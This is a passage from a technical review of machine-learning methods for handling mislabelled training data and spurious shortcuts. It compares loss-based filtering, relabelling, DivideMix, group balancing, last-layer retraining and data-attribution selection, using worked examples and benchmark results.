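A high loss means that the model gives the recorded label a low probability, which can happen even when the label is correct. The table adds a correctly labelled sparrow and a gull in fog to the earlier example of the mallard and the mislabelled sparrow, whose forest background the network associates with landbirds. The network can't recognise the gull's background and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.20.

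| Kind of example | Illustration | Loss | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Sparrow in a forest, labelled "waterbird" | High (3.0) | Remove or relabel |
| Shortcut-aligned | Sparrow in a forest, labelled "landbird" | Low (0.05) | Keep, perhaps with less weight |
| Shortcut-conflicting | Mallard in a forest, labelled "waterbird" | High (3.0) | Keep, perhaps with more weight |
| Correct but unusual | Gull on a lake in thick fog, labelled "waterbird" | High (1.6) | Keep |

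The mallard and the mislabelled sparrow have the same loss, so even a more complicated rule than a threshold, such as removing only losses within a certain range, can't separate them. EL2N and the margin can't either, because both are computed from the network's output and the recorded label, which are the same for both images. The images differ in their correct label, which the method is supposed to discover. In real data the losses are rarely identical, but the ranges for the three kinds can overlap heavily. The fourth kind is common too, as suggested by the 8.8% of official CIFAR-100 labels that didn't match the early ViT-S's predictions.

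A wrong label that matches the background, such as "landbird" for the mallard, escapes notice altogether because its loss is only 0.05.

Telling these cases apart requires more information than a single model's predictions. Training more networks probably won't separate the mallard from the sparrow if they all learn the background, because both images would rank among the hardest every time. Comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in an embedding helps only if the embedding represents the bird more strongly than the forest. A person could tell the two apart by looking at the photographs, so high-loss examples are worth sending for human review when there are few enough of them.

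### Finding shortcuts from low losses

Networks fit shortcut-aligned examples quickly, so a filter for shortcuts can use the same procedure with the sign of the score reversed. Minchev and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by colouring a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner of 85% of the images in three classes (airplane, bird and deer). The colour depended on the class. This marked 12,750 images, or 25.5% of the training set. They then trained a small convolutional network for five epochs and removed the 25% of images with the lowest loss.

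The paper reports that the filter results in "> 85% of prefiltered shortcut data", which could mean two things. If the filter removed over 85% of the images marked with a patch, it caught at least 10,838 of them. If over 85% of the removed images were marked, it caught at least 10,625. The two results are nearly the same because the filter removed almost as many images as were marked. Either way, the share of marked images in the data fell from 25.5% to below 6%, whereas random removal would have left it unchanged.

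The filter also removed more than two thirds of the airplane, bird and deer examples. To compensate, Minchev and colleagues weighted the classes differently in the final training.

This is good evidence that an easy, artificial shortcut produces low losses. It doesn't test the harder case, in which a patch's colour points to the wrong class, because no image had such a patch. The user also has to know in advance which fault to look for. If a dataset contained both this shortcut and 10% wrong labels, and all the wrong labels had high losses, removing the lowest-loss quarter would raise the share of wrong labels to 13.3%. Removing the highest-loss quarter would leave most of the marked images and increase their share of the data.

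## Does removing suspected label errors restore accuracy?

Removing suspected label errors usually restores part of the accuracy lost to label noise, and sometimes most of it. The gain is large when many labels are wrong and the filter is precise. It can disappear when few labels are wrong or when the filter discards too many correct labels. On CIFAR-10N, methods that discard the suspect labels but keep training on the images do considerably better than methods that discard the images too.

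### Fewer errors, but fewer images

A filter lowers the noise rate but also shrinks the training set. Let e be the noise rate, p the share of examples that the filter removes, and t the share of the removed examples whose labels really are wrong. As Minchev and colleagues set out, the noise rate in the remaining data is

(e − tp) / (1 − p)

until no wrong labels are left. A filter that picks examples at random has t = e, and the formula then gives e again, so random removal costs data without lowering the noise rate.

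Their CIFAR-10 experiment from the previous section started with 50,000 images, 30% of them mislabeled (e = 0.30). Of the 12,500 images removed (p = 0.25), about 11,250 had wrong labels (t ≈ 0.9). The final networks therefore learned from 37,500 images with a noise rate of about (0.30 − 0.225)/0.75, or 10%.

To weigh the two effects, Minchev and colleagues assume that a model's error is at most

A × noise rate + B / √(number of examples)

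A reflects how much wrong labels hurt the model, and B reflects how much a shortage of data hurts it. In the CIFAR-10 case, filtering cuts the first term by two thirds and raises the second by about 15%. This makes the bound worse only if B is more than about 289 times A, which means that before filtering, the shortage of data already contributes over four times as much to the bound as the wrong labels do. Filtering can lower the bound by at most eA, however, so it helps little when few labels are wrong.

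The formula also has a less obvious consequence. With u = 1 − p for the share of data kept, the bound becomes

At − A(t − e)/u + B/√(nu)

As u grows, this expression can rise and then fall, but never fall and then rise. It is therefore always lowest either when no examples are removed or when enough are removed that no wrong labels are left. With t = 0.9, the second option means removing a third of CIFAR-10. With real filters, t falls as p rises, because examples lower in the ranking are less likely to be errors, so a moderate p can be best.

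Some correctly labelled images are more useful than others, which the bound does not account for. Horváth and colleagues gave wrong labels to the 25% of CIFAR-10 images with the largest gradients, then used various rules to select a quarter of the data. They trained the same 19-layer network on each selection for the same number of steps.

| Rule for choosing the quarter to keep | Wrong labels among those kept | Test accuracy |
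|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.2% | 74.7% |
| Lowest loss, by a mixture model | 0.05% | 77.4% |
| Highest AUM | 0.1% | 79.7% |
| Highest DR-IS | 7.2% | 81.9% |
| Highest TRV | 3.6% | 85.9% |

The two cleanest selections consist mostly of easy images and do worse than two selections with far more errors. Keeping only a quarter of the data exaggerates the problem, since three quarters of the labels were correct. The last three rules ranked in the opposite order on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, where AUM gave 76.9%, DR-IS 71.4% and TRV 66.8%.

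### How much accuracy the CIFAR-10 filter recovered

Minchev and colleagues used the filtered data to train eight small networks, each with four convolutional layers. The networks differed only in the strength of a penalty on large weights, which ranged from 0.003 to 0.02. A stronger penalty makes it harder for a network to memorise wrong labels, but also harder to learn from correct ones. Without filtering, the networks scored between 52% and 62.5% on correctly labelled test images. With a filter tuned to each network, accuracy rose to about 67%, a gain of 4.5 to 15 points. The gains were largest for the networks whose accuracy the noise had reduced most.

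These gains are somewhat optimistic because, for each network, the experimenters tried several values of p and chose the one that did best on correctly labelled test images, which a practitioner would not have. They show the accuracy of the same networks trained on correct labels only as a curve, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the lost accuracy filtering recovered. They also did not compare the filter with a robust loss such as GCE.

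Results on tabular data were mixed. The Adult dataset contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Minchev and colleagues again made 30% of the labels wrong, and measured performance by macro-F1, a score that counts the rarer class as much as the common one. Filtering raised the score of a support vector machine classifier from 0.17 to 0.48. A small neural network's score stayed at 0.63, with no statistically significant change.

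### One filter for many models

The publisher of a public dataset can't tune a filter to every model that people will train on it. Minchev and colleagues therefore measured how much users lose by sharing one filter. For each model, the loss is

(error with the shared filter − error with its own best filter) / error with its own best filter

On CIFAR-10, the relative increase in error averaged 2.2% across all eight networks and 1.5% for pairs of networks. For a network with 33% error using its own filter, a 2.2% increase raises the error to 33.7%, so accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. On Adult, the increase averaged 1.4% for all seven models and 1.2% for pairs. Results were similar with a filter based on confident learning and with an artificial filter whose precision could be set exactly.

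The loss from sharing a filter grows with the variety of models, because they need different amounts of filtering. Presumably, a network with a weak penalty benefits from removing more images, while a strongly penalised one resists wrong labels better and can make use of the images that would be removed. Dataset size had little effect on the loss, which favours sharing for large datasets, where filtering is expensive. Minchev and colleagues prove that eight users can split the cost of one filter so that none of them would rather pay for their own, provided the full cost is more than 8/7 of their average loss in performance, measured in the same units. That condition is easy to meet when the loss is under one point of accuracy.

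### Filtering and retraining pretrained networks

Li and colleagues report much larger gains. They fine-tuned ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, a pretrained convolutional network, for 40 epochs on image datasets with human, web or simulated errors. They removed the images their label-swap method flagged, then trained again with the same settings. Accuracy rose in all 22 combinations of network and noisy dataset, by 11.6 points on average. The gains were 28 to 47 points with 60% symmetric noise. The two networks gained 11.6 and 17.0 points on the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N.

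Two controls make the result more convincing. Removing the same number of images at random changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points in either direction. With 60% symmetric noise, this meant removing about half of the data. A pretrained network can evidently lose that much of a noisy training set without much harm, so its B in the bound is small. On datasets with their original labels, the method removed at most 1.2% of the images and changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points, so filtering data that didn't need it did almost no harm.

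For ViT-S, they also compared three ways of choosing which images to remove. The figures are averages over 11 noisy datasets.

| Images removed | Share with wrong labels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by label swap | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Highest loss after 40 epochs (same number) | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Flagged by confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |

Confident learning removed up to 2.8 times as many images and a larger share of correct labels, yet did just as well. The comparison puts the loss at a disadvantage, because the loss ranks label errors far better after two epochs than after 40. A filter based on the early loss would probably close most of the gap.

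The experiment also overstates the benefit of every filter. Li and colleagues deliberately trained the original networks well past their best epoch, so some of the gain comes only from undoing late memorisation. The experiment by Horváth and colleagues gives an idea of how much. Their network scored 74.9% when trained to the end on all the noisy data, 81.6% at its best epoch, and 85.9% when trained on the quarter of the data selected by TRV. Stopping at the best epoch would therefore have provided about 60% of the 11-point improvement without removing any images, though they needed the test set to identify that epoch.

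### Filtering throughout training

A filter that runs only once can't correct its early mistakes. *Step-E* (Du, 2025) tested one that ranks all images by loss in every epoch and trains only on those with the lowest losses. The filter drops nothing for the first 10 of 60 epochs, then gradually raises the dropped share to a maximum of five percentage points above the noise rate. An image dropped in one epoch can return in a later one if its loss has fallen.

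Du trained ResNet-18 on the majority-vote human labels of CIFAR-10N and on the human labels of CIFAR-100N, a relabelled CIFAR-100 with about 40% label noise. The "one-time filter" drops the highest-loss images once, after the tenth epoch.

| Training method | CIFAR-100N | CIFAR-10N, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on noisy labels | 43.3% | 83.9% |
| One-time filter | 43.9% | – |
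| Step-E | 50.4% | 85.3% |
| Standard training on correct labels | 60.5% | 85.9% |

On CIFAR-100N, Step-E recovered 7.1 of the 17.2 accuracy points lost to noise, while the one-time filter recovered only 0.6. The formula for the remaining noise helps explain the difference. Du measured the quality of each filter by its F1 score, which is twice the number of errors caught divided by the number of images dropped plus the number of errors in the data. The one-time filter scored 62.4%. Since it dropped about 45% of the images, only 59% of those can have been mislabelled. It therefore discarded roughly 9,000 correctly labelled images and left a noise rate of about 25%. Step-E scored 72.2%, which implies that it discarded about 7,000 correctly labelled images and left a noise rate of 17%.

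On CIFAR-10N, Step-E recovered 1.4 of the 2.0 accuracy points lost to label noise, but this result comes from a single training run. Du's networks may also have been undertrained, because they reached 85.9% with correct labels, whereas the eight-layer network of Wang and colleagues reached 90.5%. Step-E was also given the noise rate, which capped the share of examples it could drop. Each epoch took 38% longer than in standard training, which is a moderate increase.

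### Correcting labels instead of removing images

Relabelling avoids the loss of data. In their benchmark of detection methods, Pickler and colleagues assume that somebody corrects every flagged label perfectly, which lets them compare detectors without the complications of removal. In the CIFAR-10 case above, perfect relabelling would leave 3,750 wrong labels among 50,000 images, or 7.5% noise, while filtering leaves the same 3,750 errors among 37,500 images, or 10%.

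Automatic relabelling is much less attractive. The label-swap method typically suggests the correct class for 73% of wrong labels. If a program changed all 12,500 flagged labels this way, it would correct about 8,210 of the 11,250 errors and leave about 3,040 wrong. It would also replace 1,250 correct labels with wrong ones. Including the errors that the filter missed, about 8,040 labels would be wrong, or 16% noise, compared with 10% after filtering. Even a program that always found the right class for a mislabelled image would only match the filter's 10%, because it would still change the 1,250 correct labels. Relabelling therefore makes most sense when people check the flagged images, because they can leave the correct labels alone.

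### Keeping the images without their labels

A wrong label says little about the image it belongs to, and a network can learn from an image without a label. Semi-supervised learning does this by combining labelled and unlabelled examples. DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi introduced in 2020, applied the idea to label noise and became the model for many later methods. It trains two networks side by side:

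1. Both networks train on all the data for a few epochs in the standard way, and stop before they memorise many wrong labels.
2. Before each further epoch, each network computes its loss on every training image. The method fits two overlapping bell curves to these losses, one for a low-loss group and one for a high-loss group, and calculates the probability w that each image belongs to the low-loss group.
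3. Images with w above a threshold, usually 0.5, keep their labels. The others become unlabelled. Each network trains on the division made by the other, so that it is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.
4. For an image that keeps its label, the training target is w × recorded label + (1 − w) × the network's own guess.
5. For an unlabelled image, the target is the average prediction of both networks over several randomly altered copies of the image.
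6. The method sharpens both kinds of target by squaring each probability and rescaling, so a guess of 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog" becomes 0.84 and 0.16.
7. The networks train on blends of pairs of images and their targets, as in Mixup. At test time, the method averages their predictions.

Suppose the low-loss group contains 70% of the images, with an average loss of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the high-loss group has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An image with a loss of 0.3 then has a 66% chance of belonging to the low-loss group. It keeps its label, but the label contributes only 66% of the target before sharpening. Step 4 applies the relabelling recipe from the first section, but with a separate weight on the recorded label for each image.

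Wang and colleagues list results for many methods on the human labels, each at its best epoch. Co-teaching+ and JoCoR are close to plain filters because each trains two networks together on the low-loss examples in each batch. Wang and colleagues developed ε-softmax and included GCE for comparison.

| Method | Approach | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
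| Cross-entropy | Standard training | 87.8% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| GCE | Robust loss | 87.9% | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ε-softmax with mean absolute error | Robust loss | 91.8% | 83.7% | 61.8% |
| Co-teaching+ | Filtering in each batch | 90.6% | 83.3% | 57.9% |
| JoCoR | Filtering in each batch | 91.4% | 83.4% | 60.0% |
| DivideMix | Keeps suspect images without labels | 95.0% | 92.6% | 71.1% |

The filters do no better than the best robust loss, which needs only one network and doesn't have to decide which labels are wrong. DivideMix beats both by about nine points on the "worst" labels. On CIFAR-100N, it beats the best robust loss by about nine points and the better filter by about eleven. When the share of wrong labels rises from 9% to 40%, its accuracy falls by 2.4 points, compared with about 10 for standard training. Wang and colleagues added similar semi-supervised steps to their own loss and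 passed 95% accuracy on the "worst" labels.

Keeping the images accounts for only part of this advantage. DivideMix also blends images, averages two networks and trains on altered copies of the images, all of which can raise accuracy even when every label is correct. These techniques probably explain much of its seven-point lead over standard training on the majority-vote labels, where only 9% of labels are wrong. They are less likely to explain its 15-point lead on the "worst" labels. A fair test of the benefit of keeping the images would be to train the same system without its unlabelled images.

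Horváth and colleagues came close to such a test. The mixture-model filter in their table is step 2 of DivideMix, used alone to choose a quarter of the data. It scored 77.4%, while the full method scored 84.8% on the same noisy labels. The comparison isn't exact, because the filter was limited to far fewer images than it would normally keep. Keeping every image doesn't always give the highest accuracy, since training on the quarter selected by TRV scored 85.9%. The full DivideMix method also took 4.8 times as long to train as a sampling method by Horváth and colleagues that reached 84.5%.

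More recent methods try to make better use of the suspect images. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that Co-teaching and similar methods assume the same noise rate in every batch, while DivideMix has to evaluate the whole training set before each epoch. Their method, Jo-SNC, sorts images within each batch, adjusting its thresholds for each class. It treats an image as correctly labelled if the image's label or its nearest neighbours' labels agree well enough with the network's predictions.

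Jo-SNC also distinguishes suspect images that belong to another class in the dataset, such as a truck labelled "automobile", from those that belong to none of the classes, which are common in images collected from the web. If the network's predictions for two altered copies of an image differ widely, Jo-SNC treats the image as belonging to none of the classes and trains the network only on which classes the image does not show. For the remaining suspect images, it trains the network on a short list of plausible classes. DivideMix does not make this distinction, so it will eventually assign a photograph of a bicycle to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, even though none of them is for bicycles.

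### Datasets where cleaning did not help

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers testing their own methods on benchmarks with a lot of label noise. One counterexample is *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), which applied three label-error detectors to 870,514 apps. The classifier predicts which apps will be removed from Google Play. The results are changes in AUC, here the probability that the classifier ranks a removed app above one that stayed.

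| Apps removed from the training data | Number of apps | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three detectors | 7,598 | −0.0003 |
| Flagged for inconsistent predictions | 264,694 | −0.0232 |
| Flagged by any detector | – | −0.0228 |

Reversing the labels of the 7,598 apps instead of removing the apps didn't help either. The largest change in AUC was a loss of 0.0055.

These results fit the trade-off described above. The 7,598 apps make up less than 1% of the data, so even if all of them had wrong labels, removing them could lower the noise rate by less than one percentage point. The second group is about 30% of the data, and the drop in AUC after removing it suggests that many of its apps had correct labels and contained information the model needed. According to the study, the null result is also open to doubt because the test labels came from the same process as the training labels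 and contain the same errors.

*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) also found that the benefit of filtering depended heavily on the size of the collection and on how noisy its labels were. It compared confident learning with a method that tracks predictions over several epochs, using three collections of Russian text with between 2,300 and 49,000 training examples.

Finding most of the label errors doesn't guarantee better accuracy. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a filter that combines neighbour disagreement, distance from the centre of a cluster, and the EL2N score. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, it caught at least 98% of errors when 40% of labels were wrong. Across all their datasets, with noise rates from 5% to 40%, they report accuracy gains in many settings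 but not all, most clearly on ImageNet-100 under heavy noise. A filter can catch nearly every error and still remove many correct labels, and that loss matters more when there are few errors.

### How errors in the test set distort the verdict

Random errors in test labels, like those in validation labels, shrink the measured difference between two models but don't reverse it. With ten classes and 9% noise, a true gain of 5 points appears as 4.5 points.

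Systematic errors are more serious, because a model trained on uncleaned data can learn to repeat them and be marked correct when the test labels contain the same errors. In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 images of vehicles, 50 of which are trucks that annotators labelled as automobiles. Annotators made the same mistake in the training data, and a filter removed those errors from the data used to train one of two models.

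| | Trained on uncleaned data | Trained on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 950 correctly labelled images | 900 | 910 |
| Right answers on the 50 mislabelled trucks | 10 | 45 |
| True accuracy | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy according to the test labels | 94.0% | 91.5% |

Cleaning improves the model by 4.5 points, but the test shows a loss of 2.5 points. This could have happened with the Google Play apps, although the published figures can't show whether it did.

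In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to flag suspect test labels in ten widely used datasets, then paid people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. Larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the original errors. Correcting the labels could therefore change which network ranked higher, particularly if mislabelled images were somewhat more common than in the official test set.

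Flawed test labels are unlikely to distort the CIFAR-10 results much. Northcutt and colleagues found errors in only 0.54% of the test labels, far too few to account for gains of 5 or 10 points. Wei and colleagues also collected the human labels of CIFAR-10N only for the training images, so learning the annotators' habits does not raise a network's test score. Results on CIFAR-100 are less reliable because 5.85% of its test labels contain errors, and differences of one or two points deserve little confidence.

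Someone cleaning a real dataset can separate the effect of cleaning the training data from the effect of correcting the test set by correcting the test set first, then using it to compare models trained on the original and the cleaned data. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) did this for handwriting recognition. Fewer than 1% of the training examples were faulty in two of its datasets, KHATT and NUST-UHWR, and the clearer evidence that cleaning the training data helped came from a third, Ajami. The study also concludes that a modest number of wrong test labels can noticeably distort the reported error rate, while wrong labels do less damage in training, where correct examples greatly outnumber them.

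## Does removing examples stop a network from using a shortcut?

Removing the right training examples, sometimes only a few hundred, can greatly reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. If the shortcut is weak, dropping the hardest examples of every class works even when nobody knows what the shortcut is. If the shortcut is strong, the same rule deletes the examples that contradict it, so choosing what to remove requires group labels or some way to infer them. Removing examples doesn't help when the shortcut matches the label perfectly.

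### A line through 100 images

Some examples that carry a shortcut contribute more than others to a network's reliance on it. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) showed this in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* by drawing a vertical line through the middle of some images in one CIFAR-10 class. To choose the images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on the unaltered data and used the EL2N score after ten epochs to measure how hard each image was. They then trained a new network with the line added to either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest images of the class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set).

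For the test, they drew the same line through every image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. The network misclassified almost none of these images if the line had been in the 100 easiest training images, and nearly all of them if it had been in the 100 hardest. Making the line cover more of the image didn't change the result for easy images, and even the least conspicuous line had a large effect in hard ones. When they repeated the experiment with sets of 100 increasingly difficult images, the errors rose faster than the difficulty.

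Researchers found a similar pattern in MultiNLI. They removed every training example with a negation word, then added "never" to the end of 100 of the 57,498 remaining examples labelled "contradiction". They also added it to test examples labelled "entailment" or "neutral" and measured worst-group accuracy on those.

| Training examples with "never" added | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
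| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

The easy examples were not harmless here, since they cost 12 points, but the hard ones cost 66.

### Why hard examples teach the shortcut

Hard examples matter more because each example's push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives its label, and p stays low for hard examples. Suppose the network recognises the objects in easy images well, so that p is 0.99 for each easy image and 0.30 for each hard one. The 100 easy images then push the network towards using the line with a total strength of 1, and the 100 hard images with a total strength of 70. Using the line doesn't increase the training loss on other classes, because none of their images contain it.

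This also fits the course of training. When the line was in easy images, the network relied on it in the first half of training and largely ignored it by the end. At the start, the network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so even 100 easy images push it towards using the line with a total strength of about 90 (0.9 each). Once it recognises the objects, that push almost disappears, and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights, could gradually erode what it learned about the line. With hard images, the push continues, and using the line is easier than memorising each image.

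Some of the hardest images may have wrong labels. If the CIFAR-10 training labels contain errors at the 0.54% rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in the test labels, each class of 5,000 images has about 27 wrong labels, and most of those images would probably be among the class's 100 hardest. A ship labelled "truck" has no core feature that points to "truck", so a line shared with other images labelled "truck" is the only simple cue that fits. This is another way wrong labels could make a network rely more on a shortcut, though the experiment doesn't separate wrongly labelled images from those that are hard for other reasons.

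### Removing hard examples from CelebA

If a network learns the shortcut from a few hard examples, removing them should be enough to prevent it. Mulchandani and Kim tested this with a gender classifier trained on 10,000 CelebA photographs: 5,000 of women without glasses, 2,500 of men with glasses and 2,500 of men without. The network can use glasses as a shortcut for predicting "male". It is least accurate on women with glasses, who don't appear in the training data.

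Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses (250 photographs, by the group sizes above) substantially raised accuracy on women with glasses, with no significant drop in overall accuracy. Removing the easiest men with glasses made no difference, even when 97% of the group (2,425 photographs) was gone and only 75 were left. (Mulchandani and Kim put the hardest 10% at 1% of the training set, but the group sizes imply 2.5%.) The number of examples with a shortcut is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do. This result also casts doubt on the low-loss filter that Minchev and colleagues used against coloured patches, because the 1,900 or so marked images it left are probably the hard ones.

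### Weak and strong shortcuts

Knowing which men wear glasses made the CelebA experiment easier than most real cases. Mulchandani and Kim found that this knowledge is unnecessary if the shortcut is weak. In that case, examples with the shortcut are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, so the hardest examples of a class include the hardest ones with the shortcut. Dropping the hardest 10% of each class in the CelebA data would remove 500 women and 500 men, and about 250 of the men would have glasses. That is 1,000 photographs instead of 250, but the user doesn't need to know that glasses are the problem.

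This rule worked on CelebA and on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong background cues. The Hard ImageNet test measured how many dog sleds the network misclassified as skis. Filters for label errors use the same operation, so when a shortcut is weak, one filter may reduce both label noise and reliance on the shortcut.

A weak shortcut can still cause errors. In one version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, images with the line were spread evenly over the range of difficulty, and the line caused 13.8% of the test images containing it to be misclassified. Methods that look for a shortcut in a trial model's errors have little evidence to use in such cases. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) likewise found that methods for inferring groups perform poorly when shortcuts are subtle.

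A strong shortcut changes how training examples rank by difficulty. In a second version of the experiment, the network misclassified 58.0% of the test images. Almost all training images with the line were in the easier half, because the line made even images with hard objects easy to fit. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the data contains almost half of the examples with the shortcut, and the hardest quarter contains only 15%.

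Dropping the hardest examples removes the wrong ones when the hardest are those that contradict the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the hardest 5% of each class is 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, exactly the number of images in each class that contradict the shortcut. In the worst case, the filter deletes all of those images and no others. A user who doesn't know the shortcut can't easily tell whether the filter could help or do serious harm.

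For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels. They remove the hardest examples only from the shortcut-aligned groups, which gives these results:

| Dataset (group labels required) | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, after removal | Average, standard training | Average, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.8% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 75.9% | 82.8% | 81.1% |

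The averages use the group shares of the original training set, so they mostly reflect aligned examples.

The Waterbirds gain comes partly from balancing the classes, not only from removing hard images. Mulchandani and Kim removed enough images to make the two classes equal in size, which means deleting at least 2,569 landbirds on land. Even deleting that many landbirds on land at random would raise landbirds on water from 5% to 16.5% of all landbirds. The MultiNLI result is better evidence that difficulty matters, because removing easy examples with negation words did not improve worst-group accuracy.

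### Balancing groups and retraining the last layer

Anyone who has group labels can also use much simpler methods. One is group balancing, which *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines as drawing a random subset from each group, equal in size to the smallest group. This leaves 224 (4 × 56) of the 4,795 images for Waterbirds and 5,548 (4 × 1,387) of the 162,770 for CelebA hair colour. In the balanced set, the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

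Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing classes and groups, by removing or reweighting examples, with the more elaborate methods of the time in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Balancing matched the worst-group accuracy of those methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter most for choosing between trained models and much less during training, so if only a few hundred examples can be labelled by group, the validation set is the best place to start.

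Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps more of what the network can learn from the full dataset. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced it in 2022. It trains the network on all the data in the standard way, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small group-balanced set. As *Decompose and Compose* (2024) explains, the idea is that standard training already teaches the network to extract both core and other features, but the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

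Suppose the last layer adds a bird score with a weight of 1 and a background score with a weight of 3. Each score is +1 for water and −1 for land. A mallard in a forest then gets 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Retraining on a balanced set pushes the background weight towards zero because the background indicates the wrong class half of the time. With weights of 1 for the bird and 0 for the background, the mallard gets +1 and is correctly classified as a waterbird.

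The balanced set should come from data that the network has not trained on. If the network has memorised its waterbirds on land, its loss on them is already close to zero, so retraining on them would barely change the weights. Fazla and Hashemi list a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, slightly above the result of Mulchandani and Kim's removal method.

### Scoring the shortcut and the core feature separately

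Without group labels, a single loss can't show whether an image is hard because of its bird or its background. Fazla and Hashemi, whose theorem on early losses explains why the background dominates, therefore compute two scores from two networks:

1. The first network learns the shortcut. It trains for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, and after each epoch every image gets a weight of exp(−loss / median loss). With a median loss of 0.05, a sparrow in a forest with that loss gets a weight of 0.37, while the mallard, with a loss of 3.0, gets practically none.
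2. The second network learns what the first one missed. During its training, the method adds the logarithm of the first network's probability to the second network's score for each class.
3. The shortcut score of an image is its average loss over the training of the first network, and the core score is its average loss over the training of the second.

Step 2 works because the first network has already accounted for the background. If it gives the mallard a probability of 0.05 for "waterbird" and 0.95 for "landbird", the second network has to favour "waterbird" by more than ln 19, or about 2.9, for the combined answer to be right. For the sparrow, the combined answer is already right, and the second network has an error of only 0.05 to correct. The second network therefore learns mostly from images that contradict the background. As a check, Fazla and Hashemi trained another network on the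 birds alone. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the two sets of scores were close to proportional, with a cosine similarity of 0.918 out of a maximum of 1.

To choose a subset, the method divides the images into two clusters by their losses under the first network. It draws at random from the high-loss cluster, which should contain most of the conflicting images, and fills the remaining places from the low-loss cluster. When it keeps at least 40% of the data, it fills those places with the images that have the lowest core scores, which leaves out the aligned images with hard birds that Mulchandani and Kim found most harmful. For smaller subsets, it usually samples evenly across the range of core scores, because a small set of only easy birds would be too uniform.

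On Waterbirds, standard training with the two classes weighted equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.2% when the network was trained on the full dataset and 91.9% when it was trained on only the chosen 10%. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The table compares the method with other ways of choosing the same number of images.

| Share of data kept | Conflicting images, if all 240 are kept | Random | Highest EL2N | All conflicting plus random aligned (needs group labels) | Fazla and Hashemi |
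|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 25% | 73.4% | 89.6% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 75.5% | 85.3% | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 78.0% | 76.4% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Smaller subsets do better in the last two columns, mainly because they contain a higher proportion of conflicting images. At 10%, choosing aligned images at random works as well as choosing them by core score, provided the user has group labels. The core score seems to matter more on other datasets. On MetaShift, which contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the method reached 79.4% with a tenth of the data, compared with 70.1% for the selection with group labels.

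The smaller dataset doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. The final Waterbirds network trained for 3,000 epochs on the 10% subset instead of 300 on the full data, so the number of updates stayed the same. Both scores also have to be computed first, although the subset can then be reused.

The method also depends on mostly correct labels. The simple EL2N rule reaches 88.1% in the table because its highest-scoring images include many that contradict the background. But when Horváth and colleagues tested the same rule on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, it selected mostly mislabelled images. If 10% of Waterbirds labels were wrong at random, about 456 mislabelled aligned images and 216 correctly labelled conflicting ones could end up in the high-loss cluster. The method draws from that cluster at random, so roughly two thirds of the images it took from there could have wrong labels.

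### Selection by data attribution

Another approach estimates how each training example affects accuracy on the worst group, without first asking whether it is hard or carries a shortcut. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, approximate the network's margin on a validation example by a sum of contributions, one from each training example. They average the contributions within each validation group g and combine them into one score for training example i:

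Aᵢ = sum over groups of [weight of g × average contribution of i to g]

Each group's weight is proportional to exp(loss on that group), so groups on which the network does badly count more. Suppose the losses on four groups are 1.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives weights of about 0.54, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.13. A training image that changes the margins of these groups by −0.02, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03 slightly raises the unweighted average margin, but its score, which is the weighted average of these changes, is −0.007. The method removes every example with a negative score and retrains the network.

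Estimating the contributions takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues use TRAK, which compares the gradients of training and validation examples. They average its estimates over 100 networks, each trained on half of the data. The standard version of their method needs group labels only for the validation set. An automatic version needs no group labels, because it divides the validation examples of each class according to which training examples they depend on.

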